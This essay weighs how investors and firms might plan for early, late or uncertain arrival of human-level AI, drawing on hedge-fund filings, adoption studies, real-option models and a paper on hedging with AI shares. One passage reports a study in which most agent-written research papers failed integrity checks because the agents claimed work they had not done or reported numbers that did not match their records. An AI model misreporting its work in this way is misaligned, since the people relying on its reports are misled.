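**Services billed by the hour** have the clearest problem. If AI cuts a legal review from 40 hours to four, a law firm that keeps its hourly rate loses 90% of its fee. The effect on profit is less certain than the effect on hours, because the firm could charge a fixed fee and keep part of the saving, and clients also pay to have someone they can hold liable for bad advice. How much the firm keeps depends on how quickly its competitors cut their fees.

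**Seat-priced software** is sold per human user, so its revenue falls when a customer needs fewer staff. Customers may also build their own version more cheaply. Both effects are plausible, but a seller that holds a customer's records can charge for each transaction instead, or sell accounts to AI agents. Software shares fell sharply and then recovered in 2026, which is a reason not to treat the question as settled.

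Outsourcing firms earn much of their margin from the gap between wages in rich and poor countries, and that gap is worth little if software handles the calls and paperwork. This argument is weakest in assuming that clients will switch to AI themselves. Many hired an outsourcer because they were bad at running the process, and they may pay the same company to run it with AI.

Some intermediaries profit from customers' inertia, such as banks that pay almost nothing on deposits and insurers that raise the price at each renewal. An AI agent that checks every alternative each month would take away much of this income. But the agent needs permission to move the money, and banks have an incentive to make that difficult. Customers who have ignored a better savings rate for ten years may also not bother to use an agent.

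Aschenbrenner goes much further than this list. He thinks that about 400 companies in the S&P 500, an index of large American firms, will end up with little value because superintelligence will shorten corporate lives from decades to years. The firm valued earlier, with earnings of $100 million, is worth $1,071 million if its average remaining life is 30 years, which implies a displacement hazard of about 3.3% a year. If its average remaining life is three years, the hazard is 33% a year and the firm is worth $254 million. The argument therefore depends almost entirely on the hazard, which nobody has measured for a typical large company.

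### A correct date does not identify the winning firms

Two investors who both expect superintelligence in 2028 can still disagree about whether to buy or sell the same stock. Aschenbrenner expects Nvidia to lose most of its value as AI makes chip design and Nvidia's software easy to copy, though many people see the company as an obvious winner. He also counts Microsoft, Apple and the chip-equipment maker ASML among the losers. He expects the chip manufacturer TSMC to do well for a few more years, until robots build better factories.

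His own favourites are Anthropic, memory chips and rented computing power. He compares the leading AI laboratories to makers of jet engines, who can set their prices, and the companies that build applications to airlines, who mostly can't. Gavin Baker, another technology investor, praised the letter but pointed out that all three bets depend on a few laboratories keeping their pricing power. If competition increases, the price of AI could fall towards its cost. According to 凤凰网, critics also noted that if AI makes intellectual property cheap enough to ruin Nvidia, competitors should be able to catch up with Anthropic.

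For stock pickers, this seems to be the weakest point of the early-arrival case. A planner can reduce the problem by holding shares in several competing firms, or by paying only for the profits expected during a shortage. The second approach is close to Aschenbrenner's own, as described in 虎嗅网's *SALP Letter 5与冯骥长文同周发布* (2026). That approach still requires guessing how long the shortage will last.

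Forecasts for individual firms can also contain basic factual errors. Aschenbrenner put Anthropic's cash at more than $200 billion, but according to the company's filing, it had $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September.

### Wages and taxes

For most households, future earnings are worth more than everything they own, so a plan that covers only savings leaves out their largest asset. Take someone with $100,000 in savings who earns $60,000 a year after inflation and expects to work for another 30 years. Discounted at 3%, those earnings are worth about $1.18 million today.

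If wages fell by nearly two-thirds after five years, as they might in Korinek and Suh's fast scenario, the loss would be about $580,000, and the savings would have to grow almost sevenfold to replace it. In the Anthropic Institute's extreme scenario, cognitive wages fall by 11.5%. The loss would then be about $104,000, still more than all the savings, even without counting the higher risk of unemployment. This is the reasoning for holding AI shares as insurance against lower wages. Electricians and care workers would need this insurance less, because wages outside cognitive work rise by a third in the extreme scenario.

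An accountant who expects early arrival therefore has reason to be wary of a large mortgage, even if they own no shares. An employee of an AI company has the opposite exposure, because their pay and shares would probably rise and fall together.

Falling wages alongside very large profits would also give governments a motive to tax the profits or take control of the companies. A tax alone need not ruin the investment. If a holding rises fivefold and the government takes half the gain, the investor still has three times the original stake. Price controls or nationalisation could leave much less. The risk of government intervention is greatest if the investor's forecast about AI proves right, so the investor cannot treat it as independent of that forecast.

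Aschenbrenner predicted in a 2024 essay that the American government would nationalise the laboratories. It has not done so, and Dubach finds that his predictions about technology and power held up better than his political ones. Pressure to do so could still grow, however. 虎嗅网 argues that displaced office workers vote and organise well, and that states are unlikely to leave such important infrastructure in private hands for long. A tax on AI profits that funded a public dividend might replace some of a household's lost wages, but investors would count it as a cost.

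### The Situational Awareness fund

Aschenbrenner founded his fund in 2024 with backing from the payments entrepreneurs Patrick and John Collison and the technology investors Nat Friedman and Daniel Gross. It bet that markets had underestimated how fast AI would improve and how much physical equipment it would need. The fund began with Nvidia, moved into power and then memory chips, and bought a stake in Anthropic in early 2025. It also bet against software companies that AI might replace. Financiers came to call this combination the "Leopold trade".

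Large American investment managers report certain holdings every quarter on a form called a 13F. According to the data service Arkolith, the fund's form for 31 March 2026 listed about $3.9 billion in shares and $1.4 billion in call options, which gain when a share rises. Its largest shareholding was Bloom Energy, which supplies power to data centres. *Every Position in Leopold Aschenbrenner's Q1 2026 13F* (2026) shows that the fund also reported $8.46 billion in put options, which gain when a share falls, on nearly every major AI chip company. The put options could have been a bet against chip makers or protection for other holdings.

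The fund gained 439% in the first half of 2026. In July, AI shares fell, and the banks that had lent to it demanded more cash. It had to sell its listed shares to the investment firm Citadel at a discount. Its leverage was reportedly as high as 400%, and its assets fell from $45 billion to around $10 billion (Son, 2026, *How Leopold Aschenbrenner built a $45 billion AI hedge fund*). If a fund's holdings are worth four times its own capital, a 25% fall wipes out that capital. Several of the fund's main holdings fell by more than 30% that month. About a day after the sale, the shares it had sold rose by 15% to 29%, according to 虎嗅网. An investor who held the same shares without borrowing would have gained from that rebound.

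The fund lost 67% in July and 65% after fees over the whole quarter, but it was still up 88.5% for the year to the end of September. These figures are consistent, since a gain of 439% followed by a loss of 65% leaves a gain of about 89%. Investors' returns depended heavily on when they joined. Based on the quarterly returns in *On Leopold Aschenbrenner* (Varun, 2026), a dollar invested at the start of April 2025 grew to almost $19 by June 2026 and was worth about $6.50 three months later. A dollar invested on 1 July 2026 was worth 35 cents by the end of September.

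Aschenbrenner has since stopped borrowing and suspended short selling, though he may return to both. His fund's reported holdings fell 92% in the quarter to 30 September (Beren, 2026, *Leopold Aschenbrenner's AI Fund Cut Its Reported Holdings 92% in One Quarter*). Its largest reported holdings at that date were $441 million of shares in SharonAI, an Australian cloud company, and call options on $389 million of shares in Bloom Energy and $333 million of shares in Nebius, another cloud company.

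A 13F is a poor guide to what such a fund will gain or lose. It leaves out short sales, loans, cash, private companies and most shares listed abroad, so it did not show the fund's stake in Anthropic before the company floated in November, or its shares in the Korean memory maker SK Hynix. It counts an option at the value of the underlying shares, which can be many times what the fund paid, and omits the option's exercise price and expiry date. A fall in chip shares nearly destroyed the fund in July, though someone who saw its $8.46 billion of put options on chip companies in May could easily have expected it to profit from such a fall.

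The form is also up to 45 days out of date when it appears. SharonAI's shares fell 58% in October and another 11% in November, but the September filing does not show whether the fund still owned them, according to Hedgeweek's *Situational Awareness rebuilt AI exposure ahead of October selloff*. The reported gain of 88.5% also excludes the October fall. After Anthropic went public, about 70% of the portfolio was in listed shares and 30% in private companies, according to Hedgeweek's *Situational Awareness loses 65% in Q3 after leveraged AI bets unravel*.

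Aschenbrenner has made a forecast that can be checked at the end of 2027. He expects OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualised revenue above $1 trillion by then, and illustrates this with 50,000 business customers each spending $20 million a year. Anthropic's annualised revenue was $81 billion in October 2026, and professional investors mostly expected it to reach between $120 billion and $200 billion by the end of 2027.

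## The case for planning on late arrival or slow adoption

A company might plan for an ordinary 2040 because it thinks laboratories will need that long to build human-level AI. Or it might expect laboratories to succeed soon but think customers, regulators and staff will take decades to make full use of the result. Many people who plan on late arrival also expect slow adoption. By the end of 2026, late arrival had become much harder to defend than slow adoption.

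### The capability argument after 2026

Someone who planned on late arrival in 2024 because language models couldn't reason now needs a different argument. *AI #196* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that in November Anthropic's Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers from 1859, and that more proofs soon followed. Within weeks, the American government and eight technology companies were urging a rapid switch to new forms of encryption after recent cryptographic advances. *AI #197* (Mowshowitz, 2026) warned that AI will crack things in ways readers had not considered. The share of code changes that one software company labelled as AI-written rose from almost nothing in mid-2025 to about 90% in April 2026.

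The better argument is that models still do some things badly, most clearly long, open-ended projects. In the test that gave agents the questions of two unpublished papers, the system had six days and $3,000 of computing for each. The papers' authors scored the results 2 and 1 out of 6, according to Huxiu's *别想了，AI还不能帮你做研究* (2026). The system settled on a hypothesis too early, didn't go back when a method failed, and left much of its time and computing budget unused.

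A larger test gave a similar result. In *Into the Unknown* (Welleck 2026), nine agents each wrote 15 follow-up papers on research directions from scientists at American national laboratories. None of the 135 papers met all of the scientists' conditions, and 114 failed an integrity check, most often because the agent claimed work it had not done or reported numbers that did not match its own records. In political science, *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers 2026) found that the newest models design better studies than a leading scholar's published ones but mostly fail to pick better questions.

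*The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) argues that a gap is growing between tasks with answers that are easy to check and tasks without them. This may explain why the same technology can prove the Riemann hypothesis but fail the two-paper test. A computer can check a proof, but nobody has a quick way to tell whether a research question was worth asking. The gap matters to investors because much of management, sales and law is also hard to check. The evidence ages quickly, though, and the test used Claude Opus 4.8, which Anthropic has since replaced. Sayash Kapoor, whose team ran the test, is also a leading advocate of the slow-impact view.

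Reliability is a separate problem from ability. If an agent gets each step of a task right 99% of the time and cannot catch its own mistakes, it will finish a 100-step task without error only 37% of the time. According to Harvard's Berkman Klein Center (2026), Kapoor and his Princeton colleague Arvind Narayanan want developers to measure reliability separately from accuracy because reliability has lagged behind. A marketing department can tolerate a 1% error rate, but at a bank that sends a million payments a day, that rate would mean 10,000 faulty payments daily.

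Machines that do physical work must be reliable, and testing them is slow and expensive. In 1995, a research car from Carnegie Mellon University steered itself for about 98% of a trip across the United States. It took another 25 years, until 2020, for the driverless-car company Waymo to open rides without a human driver to the general public. However, today's robots learn with far better software than the 1995 car had.

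### Why use may spread slowly anyway

Narayanan and Kapoor made the best-known case for slow adoption in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They call AI "normal" because they expect people to stay in control of it and its effects on the economy to arrive over decades. They still expect it to be about as important as electricity and the internet, which they also count as normal technologies.

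They divide the process into stages. Researchers invent a method, such as the language model. Companies turn it into products. People decide to use the products, and then firms, professions and laws change to take advantage of them. Each stage can move only so fast, and a better model speeds up only some of them. A hospital that gets a more accurate diagnostic system still has to connect it to patient records, train its doctors and find out who is liable for a mistake.

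In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor respond to the common objection that ChatGPT's rapid early growth shows the old limits on the speed of adoption no longer apply. They reply that access is not the same as use. Almost a year after OpenAI released its "thinking" models, which reason before they answer, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT users used one on a given day. A survey found that most American doctors used AI, but much of this use was for chores such as transcribing notes. The share who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose from 11% in 2023 to 12% in 2024.

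They also point out that AI often speeds up a part of the work that was not causing the delay, because earlier software had already made that part fast. American air traffic control still depends on mid-20th-century technology despite the obvious drawbacks, but the upgrade is not being held up by a lack of better algorithms. In law, both sides of a dispute can use AI to produce more documents, which adds work without settling the case any sooner.

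These usage figures are more than a year old, so they are weak evidence about 2026. *The paradox at the core of the AI revolution* (Gordon, 2026) reports a more recent claim by Ming Lu, an adviser at the investment firm KKR, that almost 90% of companies use AI but only 6% see results. Lu blames the way companies organise themselves. The 6% figure depends on what a company counts as a result, so it is better evidence of disappointment among managers than of AI's effect on output.

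### Acemoglu's estimate

The economist Daron Acemoglu quantified the slow view in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024) by multiplying the share of the economy's work that AI takes over by the average cost saving on that work.

AI could affect about 19.9% of work, by his estimate, and firms would find it profitable to use AI for 23% of that within ten years. Multiplying these gives 4.6% of all work. Experiments with early AI tools suggested a saving of about 27% in labour costs, and since labour makes up a little over half of total costs, the overall saving is about 14.4%. The gain in productivity is then

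4.6% × 14.4% = 0.66%

over the whole decade, or less than 0.07% a year. Acemoglu lowers this to 0.53% because the experiments used easy tasks, and AI will probably save less on harder ones.

The multiplication is sound for small changes, but the inputs are out of date. The 27% comes from tools that helped people write text or answer customers, before AI agents could take on a whole job. If AI could do half of all work, firms used it for half of that, and it cut labour costs there by 50%, the gain would be about 6.7%, ten times Acemoglu's figure. Spread over ten years, that is around 0.65% a year, a substantial boost but not an upheaval. The method also leaves out new products and scientific discoveries, which people who expect early arrival think will produce most of the gain.

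### The steps that AI leaves alone

The bottleneck argument explains why a huge improvement in one task can have a small effect on total output. Suppose an insurance adjuster spends half the week inspecting damaged houses and the other half writing reports. If AI writes the reports instantly, the adjuster can spend the whole week on inspections and finish twice as many claims. Better AI reports can't raise that number further, because each inspection takes as long as before.

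Checking the AI's work lowers the gain further. If reading its reports takes a tenth of the time each claim used to take, output rises by only 67%. If the number of damaged houses stays the same, the insurer settles no more claims than before and needs fewer adjusters.

The same arithmetic limits the speed-up of AI research. The limit weakens as AI takes over more of the job, so the argument supports slow change only while people still do a sizeable share of the steps.

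### Two studies of programmers

Programming is a good test of this argument because AI is unusually good at it and programmers leave detailed records. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told the engineers to use AI to double the number of pull requests (batches of code changes submitted for checking) each of them completed within a year.

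The company reached that point in the tenth month. The average rose from 21.2 pull requests per developer a month to 44.3, or 2.09 times as many. Some of that increase might have happened without AI, so He and colleagues compared the change in each developer's output after adopting AI with the change among coworkers whose AI use had stayed the same. Their main estimate is that AI raised output by 46%. Two alternative methods gave estimates of roughly 14% and 18%, which were hard to distinguish from zero, though these methods probably understate a gain that grows with use.

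The typical pull request got larger, so developers didn't reach the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. The gain was 44% in code projects started since 2022 but only 12% in older ones, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero. Most large companies run on old code, so they may gain less than this company, which also gave its staff AI tools without spending limits.

Work also piled up in code review. Pull requests tripled while the number of reviewers rose by half, so each reviewer had twice as many to handle. Humans reviewed 68% of pull requests, down from 89%, and more of their reviews were approvals without comment. Automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. The share of changes that developers later had to undo stayed flat, so the quality of the company's code doesn't seem to have clearly declined.

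In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed the work further, from the first line of code to the finished product. They studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier, when fewer people had access to such tools.

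Developers who adopted all three generations of tools, up to autonomous agents, wrote about 17 times as many lines of code. Their commits, the saved changes that the study uses to measure coding activity, rose by 180%. They worked on 50% more projects but published only 30% more releases, the packaged versions that people can install.

Demirer and colleagues explain the drop with a model in which each stage combines the previous stage's output with human effort, and neither can easily replace the other. Their estimates imply that unlimited free code would raise releases by only about 10% if AI helped with nothing else. Agents that work alongside the developer already raise releases by 20%, because they also help with later stages.

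The extra software has not attracted many extra users. The number of new apps in Apple's store rose from 30,000–50,000 a month to about 100,000 by April 2026, but total use of new apps in their first three months stayed roughly flat. The share of new apps with fewer than ten ratings rose from 79% to 86%. Demirer and colleagues can't tell whether the new apps are bad or people just haven't found them. They also couldn't see software that companies build for their own use, where some of the largest savings might be.

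Both studies support the bottleneck argument, but neither shows that change must take decades. A company that doubles its output in ten months has reorganised quickly by historical standards.

### Electricity and today's faster uptake

The historical benchmark for slow adoption comes largely from steam and electricity. James Watt patented his improved steam engine in 1769, but the gains for the British economy came only after 1830, according to the economic historian Nicholas Crafts (cited in IMF, 2025). Electric motors supplied about 5% of the power in American factories in 1900 and more than half by 1920.

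The economist Paul David explained why electricity was slow to raise factory productivity. Steam-powered factories ran all their machines from overhead shafts connected to one big engine. Owners who replaced the engine with a big electric motor gained almost nothing. The gains came when they gave each machine its own small motor, as *New technologies take time to reach the productivity stats* recounts. They could then arrange the machines in the order of the work, in a lighter, single-storey building. Many firms didn't make this change until their old factory wore out.

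AI is spreading much faster than that, since nobody has to tear down a factory to install it. By the end of 2024, two and a half years after the first popular AI coding assistant came out, American programmers were using AI to write around a third of new software functions, according to Utrecht University's *Productivity of AI use in software coding not equal among users*.

Programming is still the most favourable case for adoption. Lambert (2026), in *When will average people feel AI's impact?*, says AI has a negligible effect on everyday life and thinks society resists change more than it did in earlier revolutions. Baily, Byrne and colleagues, economists at the Brookings Institution and the Federal Reserve, expect generative AI to raise productivity but call the integration of such technologies "a protracted process". Firms will probably have to rearrange work around AI, as they did around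 electricity, but the time that took is a poor guide to how many years they will need.

### Who gains and who loses

Under late arrival or slow use, most sectors change gradually, and the winners look quite different from those under early arrival.

**Incumbents with customers and data** do well because they can buy the same AI as a start-up and have time to learn how to use it. For a firm with $1 billion in sales and $900 million in costs, a 2% cut in costs raises profit by 18%, from $100 million to $118 million. The firm keeps that gain only until its competitors make the same cut and lower their prices. Firms with loyal customers or few rivals will keep it longest, although an old computer system could delay the saving.

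**Firms that install and adapt AI** have years of work ahead. At the company that He and colleagues studied, heavy users of AI roughly tripled their output between the first month and the ninth, while light users gained nothing. Heavy users may have been more productive to begin with, but the gap suggests that firms will pay for help with training and redesign. AI laboratories also want this business, and OpenAI already sends engineers to work with customers such as the tractor maker John Deere. Installers that charge by the hour would also be among the first to suffer if AI could install itself.

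**Health care** faces growing demand from aging populations, and licensing rules slow new competitors. AI can take over notes, scheduling and some analysis of scans while doctors keep responsibility for the patient. Drug companies may find promising compounds faster, but clinical trials still take years, so a firm that knows how to run trials keeps its advantage. But insurers and governments pay most of the bills and may insist on lower prices.

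**Industry** gains in a similar way. AI can predict when a machine will fail or design a lighter part, but someone still has to own the factory and make the part. The savings are modest each year but add up over a long period, which suits an investor who paid a moderate price.

**Firms financed on the promise of rapid growth** are the main losers, even if their technology works. Suppose a start-up's investors require a return of 15% a year and its profits arrive five years later than planned. The company is worth about half as much today, because 1.15⁵ is about 2. If it also loses $200 million a year while it waits, it needs another $1 billion. Lenders to data centres built ahead of demand face a similar risk. Makers of specialised products, by contrast, may have longer to earn back what they spent.

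This map is an inference from the bottleneck argument, and nobody has yet tested it over a long enough period. It can also mislead investors who ignore price, since an excellent hospital company is a bad investment if its share price already reflects decades of steady growth.

### Whether AI can remove the bottlenecks too

People who expect early arrival reply that every bottleneck is another task AI could learn. In *AI is not a normal technology*, theahura (2026) sees no reason why AI couldn't learn any job a person does, including managing other AIs. A company could pay people to record themselves doing the work and then train a model on the recordings. New firms could design their work around AI from the start and take customers from incumbents that were too slow to reorganise.

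The two programming studies give this reply some support. When human reviewers couldn't keep up, the company automated much of the review. Demirer and colleagues find that the bottleneck is moving towards the finished product as agents take on later stages, and they expect the gap between coding and releases to narrow.

But some bottlenecks aren't tasks in this sense. Researchers running a drug trial have to wait to see whether patients get better, and legislators have to vote before the law changes. Kapoor and colleagues accept that even these delays can shrink, for example if regulators allow computer simulation to replace part of a trial. But Kapoor and colleagues think people and institutions will set the pace of such reforms.

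Several kinds of evidence would show that AI is removing the bottlenecks. In software, releases and actual use would grow almost as fast as coding activity, and the gains in old code would catch up with those in new code. Companies would drop human checks without a rise in failures, and insurers would agree to cover those companies. Outside software, firms founded around AI would win a noticeable share of a regulated market such as banking or health care. Rising benchmark scores wouldn't be enough to show this, because they are consistent with slow adoption.

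Self-improving AI would be the hardest test of this argument. In 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor thought self-improvement would not get around the limits outside the laboratory, but they admitted in a footnote that their thesis was more likely to be wrong if AI achieved it. By July 2026, in *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan was defending the framework as correct "unless and until" some break with the past, such as self-improvement, occurs. He still doubted that any laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work. An investor who relies on this argument to buy a 30-year asset is also betting that no such break will come in that time, or that the asset would survive it.

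## The case for plans that do not depend on the date

Investors who buy a 30-year asset because they expect slow AI adoption, or sell it because they expect superintelligence in 2028, are betting on a date. The third group of planners thinks nobody knows the date well enough to make either bet. They accept that a plan suited to both slow adoption and early superintelligence will rarely be the best one for either.

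### Why the range of dates should be wide

Toby Ord set out this view in an essay that Forethought published in March 2026. Well-informed people with the same evidence still disagree by decades about when human-level AI will arrive. A planner who settles on a few particular years must believe that almost everyone who expects a different date is wrong. But when equally informed people disagree, each side is closer to the truth about half the time.

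The weak point is the assumption that forecasters are "equally informed". Todd's scores show that some groups have forecast AI much better than others, which is a reason to give them more weight. But their record covers only benchmarks and revenue over a year or two. Sarma and colleagues rate trends in computing power and investment as robust signals of direction, but they rate forecasts of specific years as weak signals because the methods behind them have no track record. They recommend using forecasts to structure scenarios instead of optimising a plan around one date.

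Ord warns against two responses to uncertainty about when human-level AI will arrive. One is to pick whichever plausible date is convenient, like a mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't. The other is to wait until the date is clear, which will probably not happen until AI is already changing things.

Probabilities still matter under this approach. Ord gives transformative AI about a 1 in 5 chance of arriving within five years, so a book that needs five years to have an effect keeps about 80% of its expected value. Kokotajlo's median for expert-level AI is 2030, and under that forecast the book would keep less than half.

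### Moves that pay in every scenario

The simplest strategy is to do things that are worth doing whenever human-level AI arrives. For example, an insurer could organize its claims records and assemble a set of past claims for testing new AI systems. If this costs $3 million and saves $1 million a year in staff time, it pays for itself in three years even if AI stops improving. If AI improves quickly, the insurer can find out within days whether a new model is good enough to use.

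A planner should check such a move against the scenario where it would help least. That may be very early arrival, since a sufficiently capable model might sort out the records by itself before the three years are up. Low debt is similarly appealing because it protects a firm against both early arrival and a collapse in AI spending, though the firm gives up some growth if neither happens. Some investors see HALO shares ("heavy assets, low obsolescence") as the stock-market equivalent.

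### Small investments that buy the right to expand

A real option is the right, but not the obligation, to make a business investment later. A pilot project can create one. Suppose the insurer is considering a $100 million system that would save $15 million a year. The system would last 15 years if AI arrives late, but only four if AI arrives early, because better AI would make the system obsolete.

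The insurer could build the full system today, or spend $8 million on a pilot and decide in two years, when it expects to know which future it is in. If it did neither, its staff would lack the experience to use a later system as well, and that system would save only $12 million a year and never repay its cost. At a 9% discount rate, the choices have these present values, in millions of dollars.

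| | Early arrival | Late arrival | Average at even odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build everything today | −51.4 | +20.9 | −15.2 |
| Pilot, then decide | −8.0 | +9.6 | +0.8 |
| Wait without a pilot | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Compared with building at once, the pilot costs the insurer $11.3 million if human-level AI arrives late, because the insurer pays for the pilot and gets the savings two years later. If it arrives early, the pilot saves the insurer $43.4 million. The pilot is the best choice if the chance of early arrival is between 21% and 55%. Below that range the insurer should build today, and above it the insurer should do nothing. So even this plan depends on a view of the date, though a much less precise one than a forecast of the year.

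The pilot is more attractive if early arrival creates an opportunity as well as a threat. If the insurer could use the better models to build a $100 million system in two years that saved $40 million a year for four years, the pilot would be worth about $17 million under early arrival too. But the pilot is less attractive if the two years bring no useful information. With the odds still even and only the original system on offer, the insurer wouldn't build, and would have spent $8 million for nothing. Ord warns that the uncertainty may last until the end, which would be a problem for real options as well as for simply waiting.

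Tewari (2026), in *Pilot Early, Commit Late*, gives a more general model, in which a firm can deploy AI now, run a pilot or wait. In words, its formula is

value of a pilot = −(cost of the pilot) + discounted average of max(later gain − cost of full system, 0).

The zero is there because the firm can decline to build. A wider spread of possible AI progress raises the value of the pilot, since the firm benefits from good outcomes and avoids most of the loss in bad ones. The later gain depends on how good AI has become and how much the firm has learned about using it. A polished demonstration is therefore worth very little if it teaches staff nothing they can reuse.

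Faster progress can also be a reason to delay the main investment. In one of Tewari's illustrations, AI is expected to become 1.8 times as useful by the second period. If the system a firm builds today captures only a fifth of that improvement, deploying now loses 0.098 units of value, waiting gains 0.014 and a pilot gains 0.117. If the firm designs the system so that new models are easy to swap in, and it captures four-fifths of the improvement, deploying now gains 0.358 and is the best choice. Tewari's calculation does not include the extra cost of such a design. Tewari works for a firm that invests in AI, and chose these numbers to show the pattern rather than taking them from real projects.

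Staging an investment doesn't always leave the investor free to decide later whether to pay the rest. Amazon agreed to invest $50 billion in OpenAI, with $15 billion at the start and another $35 billion once certain conditions are met. According to GeekWire's *Filings*, reaching an undisclosed milestone could require Amazon to pay the $35 billion on five business days' notice. Some journalists have speculated that the milestone is AGI, in which case Amazon's payment would depend on when AGI arrives, which nobody knows.

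Real options also favour shareholders over lenders. Gandhi, Lu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Equity Prices the Opportunity, Debt Prices the Risk* that the release of ChatGPT gave firms a real option to restructure their workforces. Share valuations rose at the firms whose staff were most exposed to generative AI, but so did the extra interest that investors demanded on those firms' bonds, by nearly 0.08 percentage points for each standard deviation of exposure. A lender shares the losses if a restructuring goes badly but gets only the agreed interest if it goes well.

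### Contracts that a firm can shorten or cancel

The tenant of the call centre could ask for the right to leave after five years of its ten-year lease. Suppose the rent is $1 million a year and the landlord wants $600,000 for this right. Leaving would save $5 million in rent. Ignoring interest, the right is worth buying if the chance of wanting to leave is above 12%.

Meta has a much larger version of this arrangement at Hyperion, a data-centre campus in Louisiana that will cost about $27 billion to develop. Funds managed by the investment firm Blue Owl own 80% of the venture. According to Meta (2025), the company will lease the whole campus for four years at first, with options to extend. Bisnow notes that such leases typically run for at least ten years. In return, Meta guaranteed part of the campus's value for the first 16 years. If it leaves and certain conditions are met, it owes the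 venture a capped payment that depends on what the campus is then worth. Meta would probably owe most after a slump in demand for data centres, which is also when it would be most likely to leave. Even so, it can change its plans more easily than a company that has ordered chips and power years ahead.

A contract can also avoid any reference to the arrival of human-level AI. OpenAI shares its revenue with Microsoft, and under their earlier agreement the payments depended on whether OpenAI had reached AGI. Microsoft (2026) announced in April that the payments would continue through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", up to a total cap. As Quartz (2026) pointed out, Microsoft no longer has to judge whether AGI has arrived to work out what the companies owe each other. This removes a likely source of lawsuits, but AI progress still affects how much revenue there is to share.

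### AI shares as insurance

A hedge is an investment that gains when something else the investor depends on loses. Microsoft's large shareholding in OpenAI is a hedge because it should gain value if OpenAI's products take customers from Microsoft's own software. A household can hedge in a similar way by owning AI shares.

*Hedging the Singularity* (Chen, 2026) models how much investors would pay for this protection. AI agents wrote the paper from a short outline, except for the preface and most of one appendix. Andrew Chen, an economist at the Federal Reserve Board, picked the best of five drafts and corrected a handful of errors by hand.

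The model has a typical household that can buy any listed share, and a group of AI owners whose assets the household can't buy, such as founders' stakes and companies that don't exist yet. Each year there is a small chance of a "singularity", a sudden jump in what AI can produce. When one occurs, total consumption rises by half but the household's share of it halves, so the household consumes 25% less. Listed AI companies' share of all dividends rises from 15% to 32%. Their dividends grow to 3.2 times their previous level, while other companies' dividends grow to 1.2 times.

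AI shares thus pay best when the household is poorest and needs the money most. The price-dividend ratio, which is a share's price divided by its yearly dividend, is

P/D = X / (1 − X),

where

X = β(1 + g)^(1−γ) × [(1 − p) + p(1 − ξ) × (φ(1 + η))^(−γ) × Γ].

X is what the household would pay today for next year's dividend, per dollar of this year's dividend. The first term in the square brackets covers a year without a singularity. The second covers a singularity that people survive, and counts each dollar of dividends more heavily because the household is poorer. The values of all future dividends add up to X + X² + X³ + …, which equals X / (1 − X).

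| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| β | Weight on next year's wellbeing compared with this year's | 0.96 |
| g | Normal yearly growth | 2% |
| γ | Aversion to risk | 4 |
| p | Yearly chance of a singularity | 0.1% to 1% |
| ξ | Chance that a singularity causes human extinction | 0% to 20% |
| η | Rise in total consumption | 50% |
| φ | Fraction of its consumption share that the household keeps | 0.5 |
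| Γ | Growth factor of dividends in a singularity | 3.2 for AI shares, 1.2 for others |

With these values, the household counts a dollar after a singularity as worth about 3.2 times as much as a dollar before it. If there were no chance of a singularity, both kinds of share would trade at about 9.5 times their dividends. The paper's exact calculations give the ratios for other cases:

| Yearly chance | Extinction risk | AI shares | Other shares |
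|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0% | 10.4 | 9.8 |
| 0.5% | 0% | 15.5 | 11.1 |
| 1% | 0% | 26.5 | 13.3 |
| 1% | 20% | 20.5 | 12.0 |

A 1% yearly chance of a singularity therefore makes AI shares twice as expensive as others, relative to their dividends. Extinction risk narrows the gap, since insurance is worthless if nobody survives to collect it. The formula would put AI shares at about 76 times their dividends in the 1% case, because it assumes that every later singularity also multiplies their dividends by 3.2. The exact calculation allows for the fact that AI companies would already pay 32% of all dividends after the first singularity, so their portion couldn't grow as fast in the second.

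The doubling shows that a small fear can have a large effect on prices, but it doesn't show that investors have this fear. According to the paper, the technology-heavy Nasdaq index has risen about 50% more than the S&P 500 since 2015, but part of the difference comes from higher earnings. The model also breaks down once the assumed yearly chance of a singularity passes about 2.8%, because with these parameters the price of AI shares becomes infinite.

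Chen reports in the preface that there is an error in Proposition 3. The proposition holds that a household without insurance may rationally want to block AI development even when the gains to society exceed the losses. The proof works only if the model leaves out extinction risk, which the paper's version includes. The share prices don't depend on this proposition.

### How much protection the shares give

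The worker with $100,000 in savings has future earnings worth $1.18 million. If a singularity cut those earnings by 25%, the loss would be about $294,000. Assuming a 1% yearly chance of a singularity and no extinction risk, the paper's method gives a rise of about 135% in AI share prices. Even with all their savings in AI shares, the worker would gain $135,000, less than half of the loss. A more cautious holding of $20,000 would gain $27,000.

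The insurance also costs money in every year without the event it covers. In such a year, AI shares return 5.8% in the model and other shares return 9.7%, because AI shares cost twice as much per dollar of dividends. After ten such years, $20,000 would grow to about $35,300 in AI shares and $50,300 in the others. If the event has a 1% chance of happening each year, the probability of ten years without it is 90%.

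The protection could also fail when the worker needs it. If private owners took most of the gains and listed AI companies' share of dividends stayed at 15%, AI shares would do no better than any others. Anthropic's flotation in November 2026 reduced this problem a little by letting anyone buy part of one leading laboratory, but the gains could still go to laboratories that don't exist yet, and investors can't buy shares in those now.

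A government might share out the gains instead. Suppose the household starts with 70% of total consumption, and after a singularity the government takes 30% of what AI owners consume and wastes 15% of the proceeds. In Chen's model, the household then consumes about 11% more than before the singularity, instead of 25% less. But once investors expected this policy, they would pay much less for private insurance, and AI shares would fall from 26.5 to about 10.6 times their dividends. Most households would accept that trade, but someone who had just put all their savings into AI shares would lose 60% of them, possibly years before receiving any help.

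AI shares can also crash without any change in wages, as they did in July 2026. A worker who lost their job that month and needed cash would have had to sell near the bottom.

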